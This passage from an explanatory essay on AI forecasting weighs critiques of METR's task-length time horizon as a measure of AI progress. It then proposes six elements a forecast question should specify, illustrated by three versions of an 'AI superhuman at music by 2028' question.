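Naam responds to three objections in an addendum: that ECI may be a poor measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. The last objection could matter a great deal when the threshold is 80 per cent success. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect system would succeed only 75 per cent of the time, so there would be no length at which it reached 80 per cent.

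Errors in METR's human times are too small to explain the 33-fold gap. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the task lengths by a factor of only 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI hardly changes between task lengths of about 2 and 30 minutes. If real work is similar, a small change in the success rate could greatly change Naam's figures of 9 and 12 minutes.

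METR had already tried to make its tests more like real work. Its update came out the day before Naam's essay, and Naam credits METR for it. Besides the test designs that its staff found useless, METR had models score philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. In August, Lifland and fellow forecasters wrote that forecasting from task lengths had "huge weaknesses", because it is unclear what task length, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder.

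By November they were relying mainly on METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, so Naam's ratios weaken the original AI 2027 forecast more than the current one. The ratios are still evidence against assuming that a model with a 27-hour benchmark score can take over 27-hour office jobs.

### What to put in a forecast question

A forecast question should specify six things:

1. **The task.** Say what the system has to produce, and from what instructions.
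2. **The people.** Say whom it has to beat, and how many of them.
3. **The budget.** Give the time, money and tools allowed on each side.
4. **The quality check.** Say who or what judges the work, and what success rate or margin counts as a win.
5. **The breadth.** List the tasks in advance, and say how many the system has to pass.
6. **The number of copies.** Say whether one copy has to do the work or any number may, and who chooses among their outputs.

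Existing contests often provide most of this. Williams recalls that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system did so in July 2025. The olympiad supplies the problems, the time limit and the marking, so it is clear that the forecasters were badly wrong.

The measure also has to still work at the forecast's deadline. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th to 80th percentile range ran from about 15 to 40 hours. By March the test was nearly too easy to measure Claude Opus 4.6, and the margin of error on its result was already wider than that range.

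In the forecast "AI will be superhuman at music by 2028", "by 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. "Superhuman" could mean at least three things, and each makes a different question. The deadline for all three questions here is 31 December 2027.

| | Volume | Quality | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Deliver new tracks to Deezer | Write and record a three-minute song from a written brief | Do ten musical jobs from a published list |
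| People | Everyone else who delivers music there | Ten songwriters who have each had a top-ten hit | An experienced professional in each job |
| Budget | No limit | One week and $5,000 per song for each side | One day and $1,000 per job for each side |
| Quality check | Deezer accepts the track | 1,000 listeners compare the songs blind | Three specialists per job compare the work blind |
| Breadth | One kind of output | Ten briefs in different styles | All ten jobs |
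| Number of copies | Any number | Any number, but no person may choose among the songs | One system, with no retraining between jobs |
| "Yes" if | AI makes more than half of December's new tracks | Listeners prefer the AI's song in at least 55% of comparisons | The AI wins at least nine jobs |

The volume question will probably resolve "yes", since AI tracks already make up more than half of the tracks delivered to Deezer on peak days. The quality question is much more open. Listeners struggle to tell AI songs from those of ordinary musicians, but hit songwriters set a higher standard, and listeners would have to prefer the AI songs, not just mistake them for human ones. Breadth looks hardest to achieve. The list of tasks might include orchestrating a piano piece, mixing a recording and accompanying a live singer, which requires responding in real time.

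Suppose two forecasters both give the three questions probabilities of 95, 40 and 10 per cent. If someone asks them only whether AI will be superhuman at music, the one who takes "superhuman" to mean volume will say 95 per cent and the one who takes it to mean breadth will say 10.

Deezer's figures could settle the volume question at no extra cost. The other two questions need somebody to organise and pay for a trial, so each should also include a rule for what happens if nobody does. The simplest rule is to cancel the question, because otherwise "no" could mean either that the AI lost or that it was never tested.
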